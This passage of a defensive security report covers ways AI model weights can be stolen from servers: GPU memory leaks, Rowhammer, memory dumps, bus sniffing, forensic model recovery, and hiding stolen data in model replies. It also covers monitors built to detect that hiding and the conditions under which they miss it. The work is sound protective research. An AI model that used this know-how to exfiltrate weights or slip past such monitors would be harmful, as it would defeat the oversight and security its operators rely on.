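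Operators of AMD's Instinct cards may still be exposed to LeftoverLocals even if they have installed every update. Since May 2024, AMD has offered an operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, this mode is off until an administrator turns it on, and it can slow down a GPU that several processes share. NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected, and Sorensen and Khlaaf saw only zeros on the NVIDIA card they tested. They suspect that earlier research on NVIDIA GPUs contributed to this result.

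All these attacks require the attacker to use the victim's GPU, either at the same time or soon afterwards. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought large cloud providers were unlikely to let customers share a GPU without strict partitioning, though they had no conclusive evidence. They call avoiding shared GPUs altogether a "blunt" mitigation. The operator of a very large model should lose little by doing so, since the model fills several GPUs anyway. But the operator's own monitoring tools and smaller models may also run on those GPUs, and an attacker who compromised one of these programs would have the same access as a hostile tenant.

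### Attacks that corrupt memory

Recent research on GPU isolation has focused on Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips in which rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed the effect on a discrete graphics card for the first time. They produced up to eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and used them to cut the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. An attacker could sabotage a model this way but would learn nothing about its weights.

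In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues corrupted the GPU's address tables, which let an ordinary user's program read and write all of the card's memory. They recovered secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and leaked the weights of a language model. They also gained full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the driver trusted because it came from the GPU.

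The researchers ran these experiments on open models on their own A6000 and assumed that its error correction was off. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence against Rowhammer. On these cards, ECC can slow programs by up to 10% and takes about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

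In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (September 2026) showed that error-correcting code (ECC) memory isn't enough to prevent Rowhammer attacks. With ECC on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average and showed that an unprivileged program could gain administrator-level control. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates NVIDIA's response to 21 August. The research-computing consortium OSG (2026) told its security contacts that the problem has no CVE number, the identifier that many vulnerability scanners search for. Operators may need to look for NVIDIA's guidance themselves.

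It's unclear how much of this applies to the GPUs that serve the largest models. All the bit flips were on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, and data-centre GPUs usually have HBM. In May 2026, the GPUBreach paper reported no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3. But it also cites an NVIDIA notice suggesting that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, the two that NVIDIA sells for large AI systems.

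Similar doubt applies to NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which partitions one GPU into separate sections for different users. Lin and colleagues list both MIG and confidential computing as "unknown" in their table of settings where the attack works. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found flaws in MIG's isolation. MIG is a reasonable way to share a GPU among teams that trust each other, but relying on it to protect valuable weights from strangers is harder to justify.

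Operators should still turn ECC on, because it blocked the earlier attacks and makes the newer one easier to notice. An error that ECC can detect but not repair makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. Faulty hardware causes the same symptom, so operators could easily replace the card without suspecting an attack. If a shared GPU fails repeatedly, they should also check whose programs were running. Only manufacturers can provide a lasting fix, for example by keeping address tables away from users' data or by checking the tables for tampering.

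### Diagnostic dumps and checkpoints

NVIDIA and AMD also provide legitimate ways to copy GPU memory. Their debugging tools can save it to a file, called a GPU core dump, when a program fails on the GPU. This is the counterpart of a crash dump on the host. A full dump of a program serving a model will contain whatever weights that GPU held. Smaller dumps, which record the state of the processor and leave out most of the memory, are often enough to find a bug.

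Checkpointing saves a running program so that it can resume later or on another machine. (In AI, "checkpoint" more often means a copy of the weights saved during training.) Cloud operators checkpoint programs to move them off a machine that needs maintenance, or to free a GPU for more urgent work. The driver pauses the program's work on the GPU and copies its GPU memory to host memory. Other software then typically writes the whole process to disk.

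A checkpoint copies GPU memory into host memory, so an image of host memory could contain the model's weights for as long as that copy exists. The saved checkpoint file could contain them too. Some serving software also moves an idle model's weights to host memory without a checkpoint, so that another model can use the GPU.

An attacker does not necessarily have to defeat any security controls to dump GPU memory or save a whole process. A program can usually dump its own GPU memory with the rights it already has. Saving a whole process generally requires administrator rights or a specific privilege that an administrator grants. On a cluster, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines often has that privilege, and anyone who controls the scheduler can use it.

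An operator can restrict these features without losing much:

- Leave full GPU dumps off in production, and reproduce crashes on machines that hold a dummy model.
- If engineers need dumps from production, use the kind that omits memory contents, and check a sample before sending any to a vendor.
- Give the right to checkpoint to one service account, and log each use.
- Turn checkpointing off for inference servers that can simply reload the model from its encrypted file.
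- Encrypt any checkpoint that does go to disk, and delete it once the program has resumed.

The fourth measure is probably the most useful. Checkpointing is valuable for a training job that would otherwise lose days of work. An inference server's weights don't change, so restarting it only interrupts the requests in progress and takes the time needed to reload the weights.

### Traffic between the CPU and the GPU

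Weights can also leak on the way to the GPU. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) reconstructed complete models from the unencrypted traffic between a CPU and a GPU. Their attacker is a customer who buys a device containing a company's private model and wants to keep the model without paying the yearly licence fee. Because the customer owns the hardware, they can attach equipment that records traffic on the PCIe link. The attack works even if the host and the GPU are each well protected.

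The team tested three small image-recognition models on three NVIDIA GeForce cards. After studying other models on the same kinds of card, they recovered the architecture and every parameter of each target in 5 to 17 minutes. The copies scored exactly the same as the originals on 10,000 test images (93.59% for one of them). Unlike LeftoverLocals, which recovered fragments, this method recovered whole models and didn't need a public copy to fill the gaps.

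The main limit was the recorder's 8 GB of memory, which was slightly too small for the traffic from a model of about 500 MB. A terabyte model is about 2,000 times larger, and its weights travel to several GPUs over separate links. Operators still shouldn't rely on an attacker's recorder being too small.

The access that Zhu and colleagues assumed better indicates who is at risk. A company that installs its model on a customer's premises has almost exactly the problem they describe. In a guarded data centre, the same attack would require an insider, or someone who tampered with the server before it arrived. Inspecting the hardware before it receives real weights, then sealing the case, makes both harder.

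Zhu and colleagues proposed encrypting the link, but noted that GPUs at the time could not do this. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation can encrypt data sent over the link when confidential computing is on.

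## Models recovered from memory in published studies

To recover a working model from a memory image, someone has to find the weights among everything else in the image, work out which layer each group of weights belongs to, and supply the code that runs them. Two forensic systems, AiP and Zen, have done this for 51 models in total, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In both cases, the researchers started with a complete memory image from a machine they controlled.

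### AiP: a model rebuilt from two images

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for investigators who need to examine a model after an accident or an attack. Some models keep learning after release, so the copy in a particular machine may differ from the manufacturer's copy. The stored file may also be encrypted, or in a country where the investigators have no authority. The paper's example is a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. An attacker might have caused this by adding doctored pictures to the data the car kept learning from. Such pictures can plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose.

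The team planted backdoors in image models to show why investigators need the model itself. A black-box test, which can only feed a model inputs and observe its outputs, ran for 41 to 58 hours per model and found no backdoors. A white-box test, which examines the weights, took about an hour and a half on each copy that AiP had recovered. It found the backdoor in every poisoned model but also raised four false alarms. A thief who had the weights would have the same advantage over someone who could only query the model.

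AiP first identifies the model in the image of host memory. It then recovers the model's tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold the weights, from whichever memory each one is in. Finally, it loads the tensors into a new process on the investigator's computer, where the model runs again.

The team tested AiP on 30 models with between 920,385 and 94,583,573 weights. At four bytes per weight, the largest takes up about 380 MB. The models used only five designs, four that classify images and one that judges whether a film review is positive. The team built each design in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks (software libraries for building and running models). The models ran on a machine with 16 GB of host memory and an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

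AiP recovered every layer and every weight of all 30 models. On the same test data, each recovered copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original, from 64.1% for the weakest model to 98.5% for the best. The weakest model's match is as informative as the best model's, because the aim was to reproduce each model, including its faults.

Recovery took between 74 seconds and 5.9 hours, depending much more on the framework than on the size of the model. Every PyTorch model took less than 11 minutes, while the fastest TensorFlow model took 17 minutes. One design with 16 million weights took 95 seconds in PyTorch and more than four hours in TensorFlow. Oygenblik and colleagues conclude that AiP scales well to large models, but their data support this only across a roughly 100-fold range of sizes, and all the models were small enough for a single GPU.

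AiP also recovered models that were still being trained. The test used ten memory captures of each of two models, taken five minutes apart, with the training data poisoned partway through. Each recovered copy matched the original's accuracy at the time of capture, and the backdoor appeared in the copies when it appeared in the originals. An inference server should be an easier case, since its weights don't change during the capture.

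AiP requires a complete image of both host and GPU memory. Oygenblik and colleagues captured host memory with standard forensic software and GPU memory with NVIDIA's debugging tools, on their own running system. They left address randomisation on (a standard protection that moves data to unpredictable locations) and used production software without debugging information, so the analysis did not rely on a specially weakened machine. The study did not test whether an attacker could gain the access needed to capture the memory. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge that trusted execution environments (TEEs) restrict memory acquisition, but note that AiP would still work on an image taken from one.

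The other condition is that the model runs on a common framework with undisguised code. The team argues that disguising a framework is difficult because each layer of software has to fit the layers above and below it. They expect that a determined developer could defeat AiP only by redesigning the framework, the GPU driver and the interface between them.

### Zen: recovering the code as well

A standard model can run again from its weights and a list of its layers. But many companies add custom layers, and a copy won't run without the code for them. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a second system that builds on AiP.

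Zen recovers the model's code as well as its weights. It compares the result with a library of known open models, picks the closest match, and applies the differences to a fresh copy of that model. The investigator can then run the recovered model and test its code. Proposed uses include checking a drone's vision system for backdoors before many more go into service, and enforcing software licences. In a case study, the team treated the open vision model YOLOv10 as a suspected breach of the licence for an earlier model, YOLOv8, and Zen correctly traced YOLOv10 to YOLOv8.

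The main test covered seven open base models and 14 customised versions of them, run on a machine with 64 GB of host memory and an NVIDIA A6000. Zen matched every model to the right base, even where up to 83% of the model's functions had changed, and all 21 ran again. Only one of the 14 customised models would run from its weights and architecture alone, after conversion to a common exchange format.

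Those 21 models include Llama 3, but most are far smaller:

| Models | Number | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, a variant of it, and Llama 3 | 3 | 6.7, 6.7 and 8.0 billion |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) and two variants | 3 | 10.7 to 134.7 million |
| Vision models | 15 | 2.2 to 56.2 million |

The median is 11.2 million parameters, so "21 models, including Llama 3" mostly describes success with models that would fit on a phone.

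The evidence is also weakest for the largest models. For the vision models, the researchers ran a standard test before and after recovery and got identical scores. They had no such test for the Llama models, whose training data is not public, so they read the models' output for 100 text samples and judged whether it was reasonable and took account of the context. The 100% score for these models means that they passed this check, which a copy with a few damaged weights might also pass. Since the Llama weights are public, comparing every recovered value with the published file would be a stronger test.

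The nanoGPT results fall in between. The team measured loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and found differences of up to 0.02 on values just over 3. The team attributes these differences to resuming training after recovery.

The threat model is the most important part of the Zen paper for a server operator. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that the memory image is uncorrupted and that no specialised defence, such as hardware memory encryption, interferes with the capture. Zen is unaffected if the model's file is encrypted, but it would be affected by memory encryption, which the study did not test. All 21 successes therefore apply only to ordinary machines, not to confidential virtual machines.

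The paper's appendix on acquisition describes only an image of host memory, so Zen adds less evidence about GPU memory than AiP does. Zen also relies on companies building on open models, so a proprietary model with its own code might not closely resemble any model in the library.

The Zen team expects some developers to try to disguise their models, but argues that tricks such as renaming layers or adding dummy code would fail because the model still has to call the same standard operations. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) propose a different disguise in *CloakLM*. Their software rearranges the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy no longer shows which ones belong together, while the serving program keeps a map of the arrangement. They report close to normal speed with Llama and Qwen models. They describe the goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and do not claim to stop anyone who controls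 the server's operating system or hypervisor, since such a person could read the map. The AiP team had this kind of control over its own machine. CloakLM could still be useful against someone who can read GPU memory but not the host.

### Phones, a small device and a processor flaw

Researchers had recovered models from memory before AiP, using other kinds of access. Phone apps were an early large-scale target, because a company that puts a model in an app gives a copy to every user. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of these, the models had no protection.

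The team then chose 82 encrypted models, installed the apps on its own phones, and tried to copy each model from memory after the app had decrypted it. It got the relevant feature working for 29 and extracted 18. Many of the failures were unrelated to security; for example, some apps required a local phone number or bank account to turn the feature on. The extracted models ranged from 160 KB to 20 MB and were used for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. Developers often buy the same model from the same supplier, so the 18 models affected 347 apps.

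One developer had encrypted an app's code as well as its model, but the team still found the decrypted model in memory. Many apps kept the decrypted model in memory until they had finished with it, then freed the memory without erasing it. The same can happen on a server, so the loading process should erase its plaintext copy of the weights once they are on the GPU.

According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a later analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps extracted 16,500 models, though the review counts models copied from an app's files as well as those taken from memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, treats run-time decryption as the weak point of encrypted models. The phone research offers little guidance on how an attacker would gain access to a server, because the attacker owned the phone.

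In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) used cold boot attacks to recover models from a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) with an Intel AI accelerator plugged in. They assumed the owner had set a password and encrypted both the storage card and the model, but the Pi still had to decrypt the model in memory before passing it to the accelerator. With physical access to the device, the researchers attacked each of six small image models 100 times. They recovered the architecture every time, and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%.

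They measured the effect of these errors as a relative drop in accuracy:

(original accuracy − recovered accuracy) ÷ original accuracy.

The largest drop was 0.5%, which would take a model from 80% accuracy to 79.6%. Unlike a decryption key, which is useless if even one bit is wrong, a neural network can tolerate errors like these because each answer depends on many weights, and a small change to a few of them usually makes little difference.

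The low error rate depended on good conditions, and recovery became much worse as the memory chip warmed up. Repeating the capture hardly helped, because many errors came back in the same places. When the team applied the higher error rates that Halderman and colleagues had reported in 2008, accuracy fell by as much as 70%, which would take the same model from 80% to 24%. The team then repaired most of that damage, so errors can't be relied on to make a stolen copy useless.

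After the team reported the problem in March 2021, Intel advised using secure hardware enclaves, a form of TEE. Won and colleagues point out that cheap host computers don't always have them. The Pi also didn't clear its main memory at start-up, whereas servers with ECC memory normally overwrite theirs.

In *CacheOut*, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) exploited a flaw in Intel processors that let one program read data that another was using on the same physical core. The attack needed neither physical access nor administrator rights. One target was a network of 376 weights that classified text as one of three languages. Having studied the same program beforehand, the researchers observed 98.4% of the weights in about 40 seconds and correctly identified 95.2%, all but about 18. When the attacker and the victim were in separate virtual machines, the attack took just over six minutes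 and identified 93.95%.

The network took up 1,504 bytes. At the 662 bytes per second that van Schaik and colleagues measured, reading a terabyte would take about 48 years. Encryption keys are a more realistic target at that speed, and the team also recovered several. Intel scheduled a fix for June 2020, so the flaw should matter only on machines that have missed years of updates. Keeping other people's programs off the cores that handle keys is still a sensible precaution against similar flaws.

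### Comparing the results

The closest result in size to Zen's Llama models comes from the GPUBreach attack. Lin and colleagues used a program with ordinary user privileges on a shared GPU to copy the weights of 7-billion-parameter models, about 16 GB of data. They used the copy only to identify each model's family and left reconstructing a working model to later research.

| Study | Access | Models | What the researchers recovered | Errors and gaps |
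|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiP, by Oygenblik and colleagues | Full control of the machine; complete host and GPU images | 30, with 0.9 to 94.6 million weights | Every layer and weight; all 30 ran again | No change in test accuracy |
| Zen, by Oygenblik and colleagues | Full control of the machine; complete host image; no memory encryption | 21, with 2.2 million to 8.0 billion weights | Weights, architecture and code; all 21 ran again | No change for vision models; loss differed by up to 0.02 for nanoGPT; Llama judged by reading |
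| Lin and colleagues | A program on the same GPU, with error correction off | Language models with 7 billion weights | A raw copy of the weights | No working model |
| Sun and colleagues | The attacker's own phone | 82 encrypted models; those extracted were 160 KB to 20 MB | 18 complete models | 11 missed; 53 never ran |
| Won and colleagues | Physical possession of the device | Six small image models | Architecture every time, and the weights | 0.04% error rate; accuracy fell by at most 0.5% |
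| Van Schaik and colleagues | A program on the same processor core | One, with 376 weights | 98.4% of the weights observed | 4.8% not correctly identified |

Both perfect scores came from studies in which the researchers had full control of the machine. Of the two attacks that needed only an ordinary program on shared hardware, one produced a raw copy and the other a slightly damaged network of 376 weights. The studies are few and had different aims, so this pattern is suggestive at best. It fits the distinction between acquisition and analysis, since AiP and Zen tested analysis and the other two mainly tested acquisition.

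### What "100% recovery" measures

Theft through a memory image requires an attacker to get the image and then to turn it into a working model. The chance of success is therefore:

P(working model) = P(complete image) × P(working model, given a complete image).

AiP and Zen measured the chance of recovering a model from a captured memory image, which was 100% in their tests. They did not measure the chance of capturing the image, because they supplied it themselves. If an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing a server's memory, the chance of getting the model this way is 1% even with perfect analysis. The chance of capture depends on the server's accounts, hypervisor, hardware and staff, and neither evaluation included any of these.

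AiP and Zen both report 100% recovery, but the figures measure different things. AiP's figure is the share of layers and weights recovered from each model, and a separate test showed that accuracy hadn't changed. Zen's is the share of models that ran again, with a looser check for the Llama models.

A success rate also depends on which attempts count. Sun and colleagues report extracting models from 66% of the apps whose machine-learning features they managed to run, although their counts, 18 out of 29, give 62%. As a share of all 82 models they set out to extract, the rate is 22%. The rate among apps they managed to run is a better guide to how well the apps protected a model in use, while the rate among all 82 models is closer to what a real attacker would have achieved with the same effort.

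Even for analysis alone, a perfect score in a small test doesn't rule out failures. If AiP's 30 models were a random sample, a system with a true success rate of about 90% would still succeed on all 30 one time in twenty. For Zen's 21 models, the equivalent rate is about 87%. Neither sample was random, because the researchers chose designs and framework versions that their systems supported. AiP's models also covered only five designs in six framework versions, so they varied less than 30 unrelated models would.

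Forensic practice is well behind these results. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose a process for investigating incidents that involve AI systems. Writing two years after AiP, they describe recovering evidence from accelerator memory as largely an aspiration with current tools, and they find little support for interpreting AI frameworks in a memory image. AiP and Zen are research prototypes that need further work to handle each new framework. These limits are not dependable protection for an operator, because better software could remove them without any change in the server's defences.

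## How far those findings apply to large inference clusters

The largest model in the AiP and Zen tests had 8 billion weights and ran on one machine with one GPU. A frontier model may have a hundred times as many weights, spread over several GPUs and often several servers. These small studies would show that someone could steal such a model through memory only if an attacker could get enough access to the servers, capture a complete memory image, turn it into a working model, and get the result out of the data centre.

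These four steps are more useful for checking where there is public evidence than for calculating a probability. Multiplying their chances, as with capture and analysis, gives about 6% if each step has a 50% chance, but any risk can be made to look small by listing more steps and giving each one a modest number. The steps are also linked, since an attacker skilled enough to take over a well-defended server has probably planned how to get the data out. And an attacker whose attempt fails unnoticed can try again.

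### Access to the servers

Fairly strong, though indirect, evidence suggests that the most capable attackers could get in. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* cited security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, a security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, not leading state hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had said that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, were out of scope for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer could stop them.

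RAND's levels cover every route to the weights, digital and physical, so these ratings don't show how hard it would be to reach the memory of a particular inference server. In 2024 RAND counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. As far as is publicly known, neither leak involved memory capture, so they don't show how hard that would be either.

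### Capturing and interpreting the memory

For the next two steps, the public evidence comes from much smaller systems. Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP by copying one machine's host memory and then, immediately afterwards, the memory of its GPU. A complete image of a frontier model would have to cover every server that holds part of it. None of the recovery studies attempted this, and they leave several other conditions untested:

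| Condition | AiP and Zen tests | A large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 million to 8.0 billion weights | Hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights |
| Distribution | One machine with one GPU | Several GPUs, often in several servers |
| Number formats | No comparison of formats | Often 8-bit or smaller |
| Serving software | Common frameworks and Python code | Possibly in-house or compiled software |

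Number formats matter because compact ones usually store each weight as a short code, and recovering the weights requires both the codes and the scaling factors that convert them back into usable values. Neither evaluation reports whether recovery works equally well for these formats.

The Zen team tested only Python systems, but expects its approach to work on systems written in C or C++ with further engineering. Oygenblik and colleagues defend their choice of customised open models by citing earlier research in which at least 89% of participants relied heavily on open-source code. That is a fair reason to think the results apply to many companies, but it is weaker evidence about the few frontier developers, who have the money and staff to write their own serving software.

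Counting any of these differences as a security control would be a mistake. Nobody has measured, for example, how much protection splitting a model across eight servers provides. AiP also does not prove that someone could recover a trillion-parameter model. An operator can check whether one administrator account or management system controls all the servers that hold the model. If one does, splitting the model does little to limit access.

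### Are the stored weights an easier target?

There is a good argument that memory capture is a secondary problem, because an administrator who can copy an inference server's memory can often read the weights file too. The file is complete and in order, and copying it requires no forensic software and doesn't risk crashing the server. Backups, test machines and the training cluster may hold more copies. If dozens of engineers can download the file, money spent on protecting memory would probably be better spent elsewhere.

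The argument fails once the operator encrypts every stored copy and lets only approved servers use the key. Someone who copies the file then can't read it, but the servers still have to decrypt the weights to use them, so memory becomes the main place where plaintext remains.

The two sides are describing different servers. An operator can find out which description fits by comparing the list of everyone who can read a plaintext weight file, or get the key-management service to decrypt an encrypted one, with the list of people who can read the servers' memory. If the first list is longer, as it probably is at many companies, protecting storage should come first.

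The first list can usually be short. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to all its weights. An engineer testing a model's answers, for instance, only needs to send it questions. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights. An operator that adopts this rule should apply it to memory dumps, snapshots and debugging as well as to files. Otherwise a single administrator could still copy the weights from memory.

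### Limiting how fast data can leave

Whether the weights come from a file or from memory, a remote attacker still has to send them out over the network. An outbound bandwidth limit, also called an egress limit, caps the rate at which data can leave. The minimum time for a transfer is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second.

For one terabyte, this gives the times mentioned earlier: about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s and 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

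The delay is useful mainly because it gives the defender time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day. A theft that takes *T* days then succeeds with probability:

(1 − *p*)ᵀ.

With a 1% daily chance of detection, a one-day theft succeeds 99% of the time and a 93-day theft about 39% of the time. If the daily chance is 5%, the 93-day theft succeeds less than 1% of the time. A bandwidth limit is therefore much more useful to an operator with good monitoring.

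Text needs so little bandwidth that a tight limit may be practical for some services. A token of English text is roughly four characters, or 32 bits, so 1 Mbit/s can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, before formatting and encryption overhead. Images, audio and video need far more.

A busy provider has less room to set a tight limit on outbound traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1 TB model whose service sends out about 1,000 GB of legitimate traffic a day, an average of 93 Mbit/s. An attacker who could use all of that capacity could copy out the whole model in about a day.

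The limit also has to apply to the cluster as a whole. Rinberg and colleagues consider a case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the model. If each server had its own 1 Mbit/s limit, together they could send 10 Gbit/s, or a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Logs, backups, software updates and monitoring data also need to count towards the total, because an attacker could send the weights through any exempt connection.

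Transfer times based on a model's full size may overstate the protection a bandwidth limit gives, because Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could shrink weights before sending them. Their main tests were on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models. Operators should leave a generous margin when they set a limit. A bandwidth limit also does not stop someone from physically removing a disk that holds the weights.

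In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict data leaving the environments that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to set limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also reported that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems.

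The announcement doesn't include the limits or their test results, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic aimed the measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In a report on the wider set of safeguards, Anthropic said that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

### Checking the replies

A service can't block its own replies to users, so an attacker who controls an inference server might hide stolen data in them, a technique called steganography. Filters for strange text are not enough, because the altered replies can read normally.

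Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would really have produced each reply. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using pseudo-random numbers that come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second run should make nearly the same choices. The system works in three steps:

1. The server that passes replies to users logs every prompt, reply and seed.
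2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of the logged replies and runs the model on them again.
3. Security staff investigate if the differences exceed a set threshold.

The second run won't match the first perfectly. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. An attacker can try to hide data among these ordinary differences, so the aim is to leave as little room for that as possible.

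Rinberg and colleagues tested the approach on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information an attacker could send undetected to less than 0.5%, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. In the 1 TB example, theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, since the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

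The trusted server can typically check a reply three to ten times faster than the reply can be generated, because it already has the full text and can process all the tokens in parallel instead of one by one. The same check can reveal bugs in the serving software, which may help justify running it.

These results depend on the trusted server following its protocol, the logs being tamper-evident, and the attacker being unable to predict which replies the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that no data leaves through side channels or physical theft. The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, so it becomes another machine whose memory the operator has to protect. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that this server could be cut off from all other networks, which would be impossible for a server that answers the public.

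Small differences are so common that a single one proves little. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of normal replies, depending on the model. Their monitor therefore adds up evidence across many replies. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each reply, multiplies the score by:

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

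*A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspiciously large mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often normal replies contain one, and λ, which is chosen based on earlier replies, sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose *q* is 5% and λ is 5. A suspicious reply multiplies the score by 5.75, and any other reply multiplies it by 0.75. On normal traffic the average factor is (0.05 × 5.75) + (0.95 × 0.75) = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Four suspicious replies in a row would take it from 1 to about 1,093, past the alarm threshold of 200.

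The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspiciously large". The chance that normal traffic ever pushes the average to 200 is at most 1 in 200. Adding another 1 in 200 for errors in estimating *q* brings the total false-alarm risk to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were when the team measured normal traffic.

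The team tested attackers with and without knowledge of the seed. For each model, it resampled the recorded replies into 1,000 streams of 250. The last column below is for the highest leakage rate the team tested with a known seed.

| Model | Seed unknown: median replies before the alarm | Seed known: share of attacks detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 100% |
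| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% |

The monitor caught every attack by someone who didn't know the seed and raised no false alarms in any of the tests. A simple alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' token categories missed all of those attacks and went off on every normal stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this tested only one crude way to use their method. Still, it shows that good scores on individual tokens may not produce a usable alarm.

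Both models with poor results in the last column are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Normal replies from these two contained more large mismatches, which made the attacker harder to detect. Many of the largest open models have the same design, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. An operator would have to measure its own model on its own servers.

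Even the undetected attacks were very slow. The one on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take some 260 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent the theft of small secrets, so an operator can't rely on it to protect the key that decrypts the weights.

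## Encrypted host memory: what it blocks and how it has been broken

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) are processor features designed to stop whoever controls the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's host memory. Both turn a customer's virtual machine into a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the hypervisor never has. This defeats most ways of capturing memory from outside the virtual machine. But since 2024 researchers have broken both features, mostly with cheap hardware attached to the server's memory.

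### How the processor locks out the hypervisor

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD designed its feature for the worst case, a hostile hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, and it can switch the machine off. It should not be able to read the machine's memory or change it unnoticed. The protection has four parts:

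1. A small separate processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine. It loads the key directly into the memory controller, the circuit that connects the processor to the memory chips. No software on the main cores can read the key.
2. Each memory access carries a tag that identifies the virtual machine behind it, and the memory controller uses the tag to choose the key. It encrypts data on the way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. Inside the processor, the data stays in plaintext.
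3. A table records which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and at which of that machine's addresses the page belongs. The hardware checks this table and refuses any attempt by the hypervisor to write to a page it doesn't own.
4. When the hypervisor takes over from the virtual machine, the processor encrypts the contents of the machine's registers.

The table is necessary because the hypervisor normally chooses which physical page each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to. With encryption alone, a hostile hypervisor could swap one page for another without decrypting either. Under SEV-SNP, it can still assign a different page, but the hardware marks that page as unaccepted, and only the virtual machine can accept it. The next read from that address causes an error instead of returning the wrong data. The virtual machine should then shut down.

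On Intel processors, trusted firmware called the TDX module manages the virtual machine's address tables and keeps them encrypted. According to documentation from enclaive, a confidential-computing company, the hypervisor picks an unused key number and the TDX module has the processor generate a key for it. The hypervisor never has access to the key.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the aim of confidential computing as requiring a customer to trust only the processor and its vendor, which still places a lot of trust in one company. Asad and colleagues mention that researchers exploited firmware flaws in AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors to extract the root secret behind attestation. With that secret, the researchers could forge attestation reports from those chips.

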